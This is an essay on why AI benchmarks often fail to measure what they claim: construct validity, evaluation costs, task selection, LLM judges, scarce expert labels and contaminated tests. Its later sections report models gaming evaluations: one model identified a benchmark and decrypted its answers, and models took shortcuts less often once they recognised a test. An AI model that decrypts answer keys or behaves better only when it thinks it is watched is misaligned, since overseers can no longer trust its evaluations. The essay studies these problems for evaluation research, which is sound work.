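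A benchmark could measure something other than what its name suggests, even if its tasks are flawless, its answers are secret and the agents tested don't cheat. Bean and colleagues examined how well researchers guard against this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, filtering them by keyword, then with a language model and finally with human reviewers, and found 445 that introduced a new benchmark for LLMs. Twenty-nine experts then assessed these papers using the same list of questions.

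Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers took all their tasks from readily available material in 12.3% of cases, and some of them in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

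These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their average chance-corrected agreement was only 0.524. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it does not describe the tests that laboratories use most today.

SWE-bench measures the ability to repair a known fault in existing code. This is a useful but small part of software engineering, which the "SWE" in its name stands for. An engineer also has to find out what users need, choose between designs, review colleagues' code and keep a system working for years.

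The difference matters most when the instructions are unclear. OpenAI notes that the original issues and fixes often came from long exchanges between a project's maintainers and its contributors. A good engineer would ask what a vague request meant, but the agent can't ask and has to guess. Removing the vague tasks makes the grading fairer, but it also removes situations where knowing to ask a sensible question is part of the skill, so a cleaner benchmark may resemble the job even less.

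A score can also depend on abilities that the benchmark isn't meant to measure. GSM8K's word problems are supposed to test reasoning, but they also require reading and arithmetic. Suppose a model understands 95% of the problems, reasons correctly about 90% of those, and gets the arithmetic right in 80% of the problems it reasons correctly about. It will score 68%. With a calculator that eliminates the arithmetic errors, it will score 86%, although its reasoning is no better. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, and object only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning in general. They recommend having the benchmark itself do the arithmetic, so that the model only has to supply the right expression.

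Researchers can look for such problems by comparing benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and agree less closely with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second check is essential for language models because a larger and better-trained model tends to do better at almost everything. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other and also with a test of legal knowledge, their agreement is poor evidence that either measures mathematics in particular.

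Comparing benchmarks with each other can't show whether a score predicts useful work, because they may all omit the same parts of a job. A more direct check for SWE-bench would be to test whether maintainers accept more changes from higher-scoring models. Only 31.2% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues compared their benchmark with any more realistic setting.

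## What evaluations cost and how far the cost can be cut

An evaluator pays to build the tasks, run the system on them, grade the results, check the grader, and keep the test working as websites, software and models change. Published figures mostly cover running the system, because model suppliers bill for it, and few teams report what they spent on people.

### Running the system

Kapoor and colleagues spent $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at single tasks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an average of $1.84 per attempt. One pass through a benchmark cost an average of $13 for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and more than $450 for Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000.

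The table shows the cost of testing one model or agent. The figures for HELM and PaperBench come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) is the source for GAIA, and *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the source for SWE-bench Verified. The remaining figures come from *CFAgentBench* (2026) and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

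| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 42 kinds of test, without agents | $85 to $10,926 |
| PaperBench (2025) | Replicating 20 research papers, with grading | About $9,500 |
| GAIA (by March 2026) | 165 questions that need web searches and reasoning | Up to $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (June 2026) | 500 software issues, three leading models | $715 to $935 |
| CFAgentBench (June 2026) | 40 construction-finance tasks, five attempts each | $0.78 to $57 |
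| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 (October 2026) | 77 tasks of up to three hours each | $285 to $30,581 |

HELM's cost range covers only the models that the researchers paid to use. Open models took 540 to 4,200 hours of GPU time, and evaluating all 30 models cost roughly $100,000.

GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive model in the table, at an average of $397 per task. It accounted for more than half of the roughly $56,000 it would cost to test all 15 models at list prices. Between 83% and 99% of each model's total cost came from tasks it never solved, because an agent can stop once it succeeds but often continues until its time runs out if it is stuck.

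Paying more does not reliably produce a better result. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,577 on one combination of model and scaffold and $171 on another, and their scores differed by only two percentage points. In *InfraBench* (2026), which tests how well agents manage computer infrastructure, three passes through 12 tasks cost between $0.82 and $193.93 depending on the agent, and the most expensive agents were not the most dependable.

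### Paying people

Evaluations need human work at several stages, and it can cost more than the computing. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports that 38 experts were paid $48,700 to prepare and clean its questions, which is more than the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent on all its runs. For *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), a test of how well models assess AI-generated images, 15 experts did about $15,000 of work at roughly $10 an hour, or about 1,500 hours. At $40 an hour, the same work would have cost about $60,000.

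A human baseline, which shows how well people do on the same tasks, adds to the cost. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, paid biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a five-hour limit, so they earned at least $40 an hour. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, used 24 experienced researchers and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they began. At least two of them attempted each task. This care matters partly because a poorly prepared baseline makes the AI system look better by comparison.

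Expert grading is slow too. On *GDPval*, each comparison of professional work took more than an hour on average. At that rate, comparing one pair of answers for each of its 220 public tasks would take over 220 hours and cost over $8,800 at $40 an hour. Having a second expert grade each pair would double both figures.

An LLM judge is cheaper but can still be expensive. Grading one PaperBench attempt with o3-mini cost about $66, or $1,320 for all 20 papers. According to the survey, grading with the stronger o1 cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, twice the cost of having an agent attempt the replications. To check its own LLM judge, *LLMEval-Fair* had 18 experts grade answers from 13 models.

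Maintenance costs are the hardest to find. Kapoor and colleagues say that before they built shared software for the job, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week. Even with that software, several scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from its interface. Li and colleagues had to repair faults in their benchmark's tasks and software, then replace the affected results with new runs.

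### Why falling prices have not made evaluation cheap

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year, but the price of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose because evaluators moved to newer models that were larger and reasoned at greater length. The paper has less data for SWE-bench Verified, with only 21 prices, than for the question-and-answer tests.

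Longer tasks also cost more per step. An agent usually sends the model the whole history of its work at every step, so if each step adds the same amount of text, the total amount sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Over three hours at a steady pace, the first hour would account for about 11% of the cost, the second for 33% and the third for 56%. Li and colleagues estimated 18%, 31% and 51%. Their estimates ignore the discounts that suppliers offer for text a model has already processed, which would make the later hours cheaper.

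The price per token is a poor guide to the price of an evaluation. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares agents whose scores on a terminal benchmark were too close to separate. Their median cost per attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token.

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, points out that an ability that is expensive to demonstrate today may soon be cheap enough for many people to use. If the ability is dangerous, testing early, despite the expense, leaves time to prepare that would be lost by waiting for prices to fall.

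### The price of precision

Halving the standard error takes four times as many independent measurements, which would raise the cost of a $40,000 evaluation to $160,000. Repeating the same tasks reduces the error less, because the error from the choice of tasks remains. The EvalEval survey calculates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

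More tasks can also be a poor purchase if the evaluator wants to rank models regardless of scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between models:

reliability = V_M/(V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_R/(ts))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT is the variance from different models doing well on different tasks, and V_MS is the corresponding variance for scaffolds. V_R is the remaining variance, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. A very large t makes two of the three error terms negligible but doesn't change V_MS/s. Most of the nine benchmarks in the study had only two scaffolds, and even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

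The shop has one chatbot with one scaffold, so this problem doesn't affect it. It mainly has to choose between more questions, more reruns and more human labels. Suppose it has 200 questions and the judge that passes 86% of answers when the true figure is 80%, and staff have graded a random 50 of the answers. With the PPI++ correction, the standard error is 4.4 points. The shop has another $400 to spend. A new question costs $2 to prepare, run and judge, a rerun of an old one costs 10 cents, and a human label costs $4 (six minutes at $40 an hour). Suppose also that half the variation in the judge's verdicts comes from differences between attempts at the same question.

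| What the shop buys for $400 | Standard error afterwards |
|---|---|
| 200 new questions | 4.1 points |
| 20 reruns of each existing question | 4.2 points |
| 100 human labels | 3.0 points |

Human labels are the best purchase at first, even though each one costs 40 times as much as a rerun, because most of the uncertainty is about the judge. Once 150 answers are labelled, labelling the last 50 would reduce the error to 2.8 points for $200, while adding 200 new questions would reduce it to 2.7 points for $400. If the shop only wanted to know which of two prompts was better, and the judge made errors at the same rates on both, new questions would be worth more from the start.

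The case for human checking is stronger when agents are expensive to run. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $68 per task on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. The same amount would pay an expert at $40 an hour to spend more than an hour and a half examining an existing attempt.

### Choosing which tasks to run

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, offers a way to learn more from fewer tasks. Its simplest form gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and predicts

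chance of passing = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

A task provides little information about a system's ability if the result is easy to predict. A system with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of passing a task of difficulty 1 and a 95% chance of passing one of difficulty −2. If p is the chance of passing, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the harder task and 0.045 for the easier one. The harder task therefore provides more than five times as much information.

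An adaptive test chooses each question according to the answers so far. It runs the question whose outcome is most uncertain, updates its estimate of the system's ability, and repeats. Because the test favours questions that the system has an even chance of passing, the raw pass rate means little. The evaluator has to estimate the full score by predicting the results on the questions the test skipped.

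*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports a trial of this on an agent at Meta that answers questions about data. The full test had 519 questions and took about three hours. The researchers estimated the difficulty of the questions from 287 earlier runs and tested the methods on 287 later ones. An adaptive test with 200 questions differed from the full score by 1.03 percentage points on average. A random 200 differed by 1.79, so most of the saving came from asking fewer questions. The adaptive test allowed for several kinds of ability, and a version that allowed for only one had an average error of 1.37 points.

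Meta used a simpler method in practice. It sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each, which gave an average error of 1.40 points with 200 questions. Everyone then runs the same fixed set, and nobody has to maintain software that chooses questions during a test. She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that had almost always passed or failed. This was less accurate for the same number of questions, and if an update breaks something that used to work, the evaluator will still record the old pass.

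Ndzomga's even simpler method for agent benchmarks keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the reduced tests ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. Predicted scores were less reliable, accounting for 90% of the variation in full scores when the evaluator had data on similar agents but 65% when the scaffold was new.

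The filter needs full results from at least five to ten agents before it can start, and from about 15 to give stable results. It fails when few tasks are of medium difficulty, as on SciCode, where only four of 65 qualified. It also discards tasks that almost no system can do. These tasks contribute little to a ranking, but an evaluator watching for a new and dangerous ability would want to know when a model first solves one.

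### Spending less on each model, attempt and verdict

Coarse-to-fine testing gives every model a short test and then spends most of the budget on the models that scored highest. Flash-HELM, a cheaper version of HELM, works this way. An evaluator choosing a product loses little, because the exact order of the worst models doesn't matter. The main risk is that a strong model scores badly on the short test by chance and never gets the long one.

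Another approach is to stop an attempt when its outcome seems clear. In one example from *EarlyEval*, an agent made the correct repair at step 23 and then took another 22 steps to test it. The method trains two small programs on past attempts, one to predict success and the other to predict failure, and ends an attempt when either prediction is confident enough. On SWE-bench Verified it saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. On two other benchmarks it saved 13% to 25%. An agent that succeeds in an unusual way is the most likely to be misjudged, since the programs are trained only on how earlier agents behaved.

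Shortening the time limit is a cruder way to cut costs and can change the ranking. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 42% of successes came after the first hour. Stopping every model at one hour would have moved Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth, partly because each of its steps took a long time.

Grading can also be made cheaper. In a *PaperBench* (2025) experiment, having the judge score related requirements in groups instead of one by one cut the cost of grading tenfold and made the judge only slightly less accurate. However, a cheap judge may introduce new biases, and it may reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

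Sharing results makes some runs unnecessary. The EvalEval survey describes laboratories, academics and auditors paying separately to run the same models on the same tests, then publishing only a final score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common format and a public collection, which by May 2026 held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The original results came in 31 formats. The common format records who ran each test and with what settings, because scores with the same label may not be comparable. For example, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another.

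According to the survey that recommends this format, using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods combined. That seems doubtful for agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves the cost, while Ndzomga's filter can remove up to 70% of the tasks. Sharing results also can't help with a model that nobody has tested yet. It is most useful for comparisons with older models and for research on evaluation itself, including methods such as item response theory that need past results for every task.

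### Why agent tests shrink less

According to the EvalEval survey, researchers have cut tests without agents by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same rankings, but they have cut agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The figures of 100 to 200 come from HELM. Other researchers reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%, and reduced a collection of 29,000 questions to 180.

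Much of the contrast comes from the size of the original tests. A sample of 100 questions is about equally precise whether it comes from 1,000 or 14,000, so a very large test can shrink a great deal before its results become too noisy. The agent benchmarks that Ndzomga studied had between 45 and 307 tasks, so cutting them a hundredfold would leave three tasks at most.

An agent's performance is also harder to predict from past results. It depends on the scaffold as well as the model, it varies between attempts, and success on one task was only weakly related to success on another. Each remaining task also still needs a long, expensive attempt.

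Costs can be cut by more than a factor of 3.5. Ndzomga chose the 30–70% range partly to remove about half the tasks, and did not look for the smallest test that would work. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a 40-task version of its benchmark that needs 17% of the usual runs, a sixfold reduction, and orders about 97% of pairs correctly. Almost any balanced selection of 40 tasks kept most of the order, which suggests that the 25 systems' performance differed enough for a rough test to separate them.

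Hardy and colleagues use a statistical model to project a similar saving from spreading tasks across benchmarks. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. They estimate that running 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71 for ranking models across different kinds of work. This loses some precision, and matching the reliability of the full set would cost about $19,000. Even with all the data, their estimates left the order of many neighbouring models uncertain.

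The cost of some evaluations can hardly be reduced. Testing a design for a scientific model on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, involves training the model 80 times, for 12 hours each time. This costs about $2,400, and the survey identifies no general way to shorten the process, because the trained model is what is being tested.

### Who can afford to evaluate

The EvalEval survey warns that if only the leading laboratories can pay for reliable results on the most expensive tests, evaluation will become concentrated in the companies that build the models. Testing six agents on PaperBench three times each would cost about $171,000, well beyond most academic budgets. Epoch AI describes some benchmarks as "prohibitively expensive for us to run internally". Gundlach and colleagues link high costs to the rise of private evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only part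 of their data.

Many useful tests are still cheap. In Ndzomga's data, the median costs of testing one agent on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard add up to about $800. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* reports 156 attempts by four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, that cost about $115 in total. On CFAgentBench, five attempts at all 40 tasks cost less than $3 with an open model.

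The leaderboard is also evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that cost has left evaluation to the laboratories, since a team led from Princeton University built it. But that team relied on grants from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI gave it free use of the models it was evaluating. Cost has made outside evaluators dependent on donors and sometimes on the companies they are checking, and it limits how often they can repeat the longest tests on the newest models.

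## Whether these are lasting limits of current methods

A team can remove some of the errors in an evaluation by taking more care. For example, showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders keeps either answer from gaining an advantage by coming first. Other errors may remain even if everyone follows the best available advice. The four main arguments for expecting this concern the resources needed for precise results, the shortage of trusted labels, disagreement about what counts as good, and the way people and models adapt to tests.

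### Precision gets more expensive

An evaluator needs four times as many tasks to detect a gap half as large. Leading models often have similar scores, and each attempt costs more as tasks get longer. If these trends continue, determining which of two leading models is better will keep getting more expensive.

By the earlier calculation, detecting a 3-point gap between two models that score near 50% takes about 3,600 shared tasks, with one attempt at each. At $1.84 an attempt, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that costs about $6,600 per model. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 costs $68 per task, so at that rate the same test would cost about $245,000 per model, and detecting a 1.5-point gap would cost almost $1 million. But that benchmark has only 77 tasks. Under the same assumptions, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is about 21 points with one attempt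 per task and 11 with ten.

Evaluators can cut costs by choosing the most informative tasks, giving every model the same tasks and reusing published results. These methods have typically made agent tests two to six times cheaper, well short of the 37-fold difference between $1.84 and $68.

A stronger reply is that many close comparisons aren't worth making. In *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (2026), ptd noted that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.6 on the index of the private evaluator Artificial Analysis, at a listed cost of $26.54, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.1 at $4. A company choosing between them has little reason to pay to confirm that the 2.5-point gap is real when Claude Fable 5.2 costs more than six times as much.

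This reply fails for rare and serious faults. Suppose the shop wants to be sure its chatbot won't refund the wrong customer. If the chatbot makes no such mistake in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a mistake. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A team can find faults with fewer runs by creating situations that provoke them, but the results will not show how often the faults occur in ordinary use.

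### Trusted labels run short

A team needs labels it trusts to measure a judge's bias. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, using it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. As models improve, fewer people are qualified to grade their work. RAND describes expert grading as expensive and slow. It also warns that LLM judges diverge from experts particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields, so trusted labels may be hardest to get in the fields where judges most need correcting.

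*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a task of this kind, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher's choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Every other model tested scored close enough to 50% that it could have been guessing.

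The study supports the claim that good labels are scarce. At first, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of their time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark.

Baig and colleagues attribute a rise in agreement from 53% to 68% to the combination of discussion and confidence ratings. Based on their figures, most of the rise seems to come from selecting confident judgements. Among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it, a difference that chance could explain. Across all judgements, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Keeping only the clearest cases makes a better benchmark but leaves the difficult cases without trustworthy labels.

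The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain. The margin of error is about 10 points for the model's score and about 9 for the human estimate, and many of the pairs share proposals. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as its overall 60%, the model scored only about 23% on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, so some of the apparent lack of judgement came from the prompt.

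A higher score wouldn't necessarily mean better judgement, because the labels record what researchers preferred. If a model could predict the value of research better than the researchers could, the benchmark would score its correct disagreements with them as mistakes.

The usual response is to test work that can be scored without an expert's opinion. A program can check every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find, though a person still has to confirm that it proves the intended statement. *TasteVal* applies the same idea to research. A model designs experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the score depends on the results and how much computing the experiments used. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

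Models beat experts on TasteVal and trail them on TASTE, but the two benchmarks test different models and measure different parts of research. TASTE tests judgment about which project is worth starting. TasteVal supplies the problem and scores the experiments, so it doesn't test the ability to pick interesting problems, even though its own definition of research taste includes this.

Later outcomes could provide labels for some of TASTE's choices, but obtaining them could be expensive. Opus 4.6 worked from human proposals for four-month projects with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 of computing a month. Carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark on that scale could cost $3 million in computing alone. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheaper outcome, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. However, papers on fashionable subjects or by well-known authors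 also tend to gather more citations, so these labels would reflect the biases of a scientific field instead of those of a judge.

### Some questions have no single right answer

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons the researchers disagreed. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions about the research question or ignorance of earlier work, all of which better preparation could reduce. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Experiments could in principle settle these. In another 21%, the researchers weighed a project's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. The remaining 19% had other causes.

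No experiment can settle a disagreement about how much each criterion should count. Suppose one proposal scores 5 for novelty and 2 for feasibility, and another scores 3 and 4. The first is better only if novelty counts for more than half of the total. A benchmark that reduces these scores to one verdict depends on someone's choice of weight, and collecting more verdicts won't show which weight is right.

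Evaluators can often avoid this problem by saying what the system is for. A foundation that funds risky long-term research should prefer the first proposal, and a student with four months should prefer the second. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, similarly argues for testing AI in specific uses. She points out that regulators test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient and do not declare it safe in general. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out weak ones.

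A public benchmark has many users, so its makers can't choose one purpose for all of them. They can still publish how the judgements split, or show how the ranking changes with different weights. This takes little extra work if they have kept each grader's verdict. Neither approach will produce a single winner, and the split will depend on who did the grading. TASTE's researchers all came from two organisations, and other experts might weigh novelty differently.

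### Tests wear out

Developers work to raise their models' scores, and answers to public tests spread online. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests of the best models.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, using OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. ARC Prize had expected models to go on needing more moves than people, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but Astra needed fewer than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics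 problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests hacking. Scores this high may reflect real ability, but these tests can hardly show whether the next model is better.

Answers can also leak while a test is running. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model, during a web research test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

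Private tests are the obvious remedy, especially if evaluators keep adding new tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its general index of ability. An organisation's own work continually provides new tasks, but someone still has to grade the results.

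Keeping test tasks private prevents outsiders from inspecting them and finding faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. Evaluators still reveal the tasks to a developer whenever they test a model on the developer's servers, unless the developer agrees not to keep them.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if a model can recognise a test by its style. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were tests. Depending on the model, a random test record was rated as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

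The experiment measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show how often they consider the question unprompted, or whether they then behave differently.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured raised their success rates substantially, and giving them a false purpose lowered them. If a model wrongly treats a test as being about finishing the job quickly, for example, it may ignore a warning that it would otherwise obey. The tests may also have been harder than the real situations, even though the researchers tried to match them,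 which could explain part of the gap.

A smaller experiment found that a similar hint made a model look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of its attempts at a task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a few days' work. They are consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, because the added sentence revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence.

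If a model takes shortcuts 34% of the time when it doesn't guess a test's purpose and 7% when it does, its overall rate could fall anywhere between those figures, depending on how often it guesses the purpose. Running more of the same tests would only measure that overall rate more precisely. The evaluator can't apply a standard correction either, because recognising a test can make a model's behaviour better or worse.

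Developers have published little about the size of this effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit records, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives almost no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. An AI judge produced the percentages by assessing evidence about the model's internal state, so they may also contain errors.

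*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) calls test recognition a crisis of validity. It cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

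OpenAI has begun to track the difference between tests and real use. This can reveal a problem only in situations that already occur in real use, so it misses many of the dangers that evaluators want to rule out before a release. Researchers can also intervene inside a model. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which they trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted as it did with real users. Outside evaluators usually lack the access to do this, and a model that developed the habit on its own might not respond the same way.

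### The case for imperfect benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who helped prove the limit on how many labels a judge can save, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". A neural network's clear win in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, helped start the deep learning boom.

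ImageNet also provides evidence that a test can rank models correctly even when its scores are inaccurate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new set of test pictures by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, so a researcher who used the old test to choose the better method would usually have chosen correctly.

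This is a good defence of benchmarks as a guide to research, but it is less convincing for agents, because changing the scaffold can erase nearly all of one model's lead over another. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to use, or whether a risky one is safe enough to release.

Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, defends basing policy on imperfect tests. He warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them, and argues that even bad ones are better than no evidence, especially if people understand what they measure. The 86% score from the shop's judge, for example, is useful if the team knows the judge is about 6 points too generous, but misleading otherwise.

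Manheim regards some conflicts as fundamental. Developers can't train a model on a test and then offer its score as proof of ability, and a secret audit is necessarily less open to the public. He thinks many more difficulties can be solved, mostly through practices that people already accept in principle.

### How much good practice can fix

Plenty of bad practice could be corrected. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers estimate the uncertainty in their comparisons. Companies also publish figures without explaining them. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found that within hours this had changed to 2%, and the previous model's rate had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. The new figures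 may well be more accurate, but a note explaining the changes would have let readers check.

The International Network's guide addresses many of the faults described earlier. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure, inspect the tasks by hand where possible, calculate whether they have enough tasks, and check automated grading against human grading on a representative sample. A shop that followed this advice would probably discover the outdated refund periods in its answer key and the judge's leniency towards bad answers.

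Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison stricter, but a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. According to the guide, whether to do this depends on the evaluator's purpose. The guide also leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

The guide also excludes agents, tests of how models tend to behave, assessments of expert-level ability and the interpretation of results. The arguments about cost, labels and recognition are strongest in these areas. For example, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, which puts such evaluations outside the guide's scope. The guide is for newcomers running existing tests, so its exclusions don't prove that these problems are insoluble. For agents, it refers readers to other documents,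 including NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks. But advice on setting up an agent's scaffold won't make a three-hour task cheap to run or supply a correct label when experts disagree.

The table sorts the main troubles by what it would take to remove them.

| Trouble | Can it be removed? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys, faulty tests, missing error bars and undocumented settings | Yes, by better practice | Inspect the tasks and publish the set-up and the uncertainty |
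| A judge's preference for one position | Yes, by better practice | Show each pair in both orders |
| Noise from the choice of tasks and from repeated attempts | Reducible only by spending | Add tasks, or more attempts if there are no more tasks |
| Uncertainty about rare failures | Reducible only by spending | Run many more realistic trials |
| A judge's other biases, where trusted labels are available | Reducible only by spending | Label a random sample for each model |
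| A judge's other biases, where trusted labels are not available | Not with an LLM judge | Test a part of the work that programs or outcomes can check |
| Graders who want different things | Not with a single score | Name the use, or report how the verdicts split |
| Leaks and tuning to the test | Not with a fixed public benchmark | Keep tasks private and replace them |
| Behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test | Not by observing tests alone | Compare with real use, or examine the model's internal activity |

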